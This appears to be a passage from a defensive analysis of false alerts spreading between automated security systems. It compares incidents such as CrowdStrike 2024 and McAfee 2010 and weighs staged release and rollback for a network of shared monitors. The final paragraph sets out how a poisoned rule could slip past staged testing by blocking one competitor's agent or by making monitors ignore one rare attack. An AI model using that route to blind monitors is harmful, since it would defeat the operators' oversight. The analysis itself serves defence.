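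Corcoran removed the page and told the site's hosting company and its domain registrar, which had both received the report. The hosting company closed the case. The registrar never answered and later disabled all of itch.io. Corcoran suspects an automated system did this because nobody had closed the ticket. He complained publicly, and the site was soon back. BrandShield says it asked only for the removal of one page. Even if its alert was wrong, most of the harm came from how the registrar handled it, since the same alert did almost no damage at the hosting company.

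### The missing AI case of 2026

No news report from 2026 seems to describe a false alert that spread from one AI-run defence to others. In the closest case, on 2 September, Microsoft Defender's link checker marked ordinary Google links as malware. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) attributes this to a classification error but doesn't say whether an AI model made it. As far as the reports show, the error stayed within Microsoft's product.

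In November 2026 a series of outages hit US banks, airlines and the National Security Agency. AI played a part in some of them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI models had found real security flaws and that some of the hurried repairs caused failures. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) said that organisations were installing more repairs at once than their systems could take. Even true warnings can therefore do damage if they arrive faster than organisations can test the repairs.

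There may have been few false alerts between AI defences because few such defences are linked, but some cases could easily go unreported. The owner of a blocked account usually sees only the block and can't tell whether it began with a person, a fixed rule or a model at another company. Vendors often describe a fault in a few words and correct it within hours. If an exchange keeps its members' reports confidential, outsiders can't trace an error from one member to the next. False reassurance is even less likely to make the news, because people don't complain about an attack that nobody noticed.

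### What the cases have in common

| Case | Automatic step | Time to correction | Work needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Falcon loaded the file | 78 minutes | Repairs by hand on many computers |
| McAfee, 2010 | Antivirus attacked a Windows file | Same day | Repairs by hand on many computers |
| Google, 2009 | Search pages showed warnings | Under an hour | None on users' computers |
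| Microsoft, 2013 | Software wrote detections | Within eight hours | New rules for accepting samples |
| Tor, 2024 | Services sent complaints | 18 days | Appeals to hosting companies |

The harm spread quickly mainly because distribution was centralized and systems acted automatically. The three accidents ended within a day because each company could withdraw the faulty file it had sent out. In the Tor case, the false evidence came from outside, and complaints would have kept arriving even if hosts dismissed each one.

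There is no proof in any of these cases that two members of an exchange coordinated false reports, and even the accusation against Kaspersky concerns a single company. Investigators may have missed collusion, since colluding vendors would look like vendors that happen to agree. Attackers may also not have needed accomplices, because other vendors can spread a false detection by copying it in good faith.

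The lack of an effective staged release also recurs, but it is overrepresented in the cases that become public. If a staged release catches a faulty update after it has crashed fifty computers, nobody writes about it, so the famous failures are the ones staging didn't catch, however well it usually works. Security executives told Reuters that companies catch many false alarms after only a few customers have received them. CrowdStrike had been updating its pattern files several times a day for years, and case reports don't show how many of those updates had smaller faults. These reports can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is.

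### What staged release and rollback have achieved

Few figures show how much rollback or staged release helped. Google's rollback cleared the false warnings within about fifteen minutes once it took effect. CrowdStrike's rollback spared every computer that connected after 05:27, but the company has not said how many there were. The only evidence on staged release from the McAfee case is a comment on Bruneau's post, which said that the commenter's company always tried new lists on a test group first and that this had "served us well".

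CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, pausing each time to look for crashes, slow computers or a jump in false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. CrowdStrike's reports were written while it was introducing these changes, so they contain no results, but the benefit could be large. If the July file had gone first to a random 1% of the 8.5 million computers, followed by a pause long enough to notice the crashes, roughly 85,000 would have failed. The pause might need to exceed 78 minutes, because crashes take longer to notice when they affect fewer computers. Pauses also slow the spread of alerts that members pass on to one another, as in the branching model.

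Releasing updates in stages delays protection for some customers. CrowdStrike's file was meant to detect a technique that attackers were already using, and customers at the end of the queue would have gone without it for longer. McAfee's engineer advised customers to delay new lists and let somebody else discover the faults. Jason asked what would happen if everybody did that. Someone has to install each update first, and it should be a group chosen for the purpose, with computers like everyone else's and staff watching for trouble.

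In a network of ten monitors, the smallest possible first group to receive a new rule is one company, or 10% of the members. That company could load the rule without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. This would have exposed an entry like Google's "/" within minutes. Rollback also has to work when the monitor itself is broken, so the correction needs a separate route to the machine, which McAfee's fix lacked.

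Staging is much weaker against deliberate poisoning. CrowdStrike's checks look for trouble that affects many computers in the test group. An attacker's rule that blocks only one competitor's agent would cause no trouble in that group unless the agent were active there. A rule that makes monitors ignore one rare kind of attack would pass even more easily, because it would cause no crashes and might slightly reduce false alarms.
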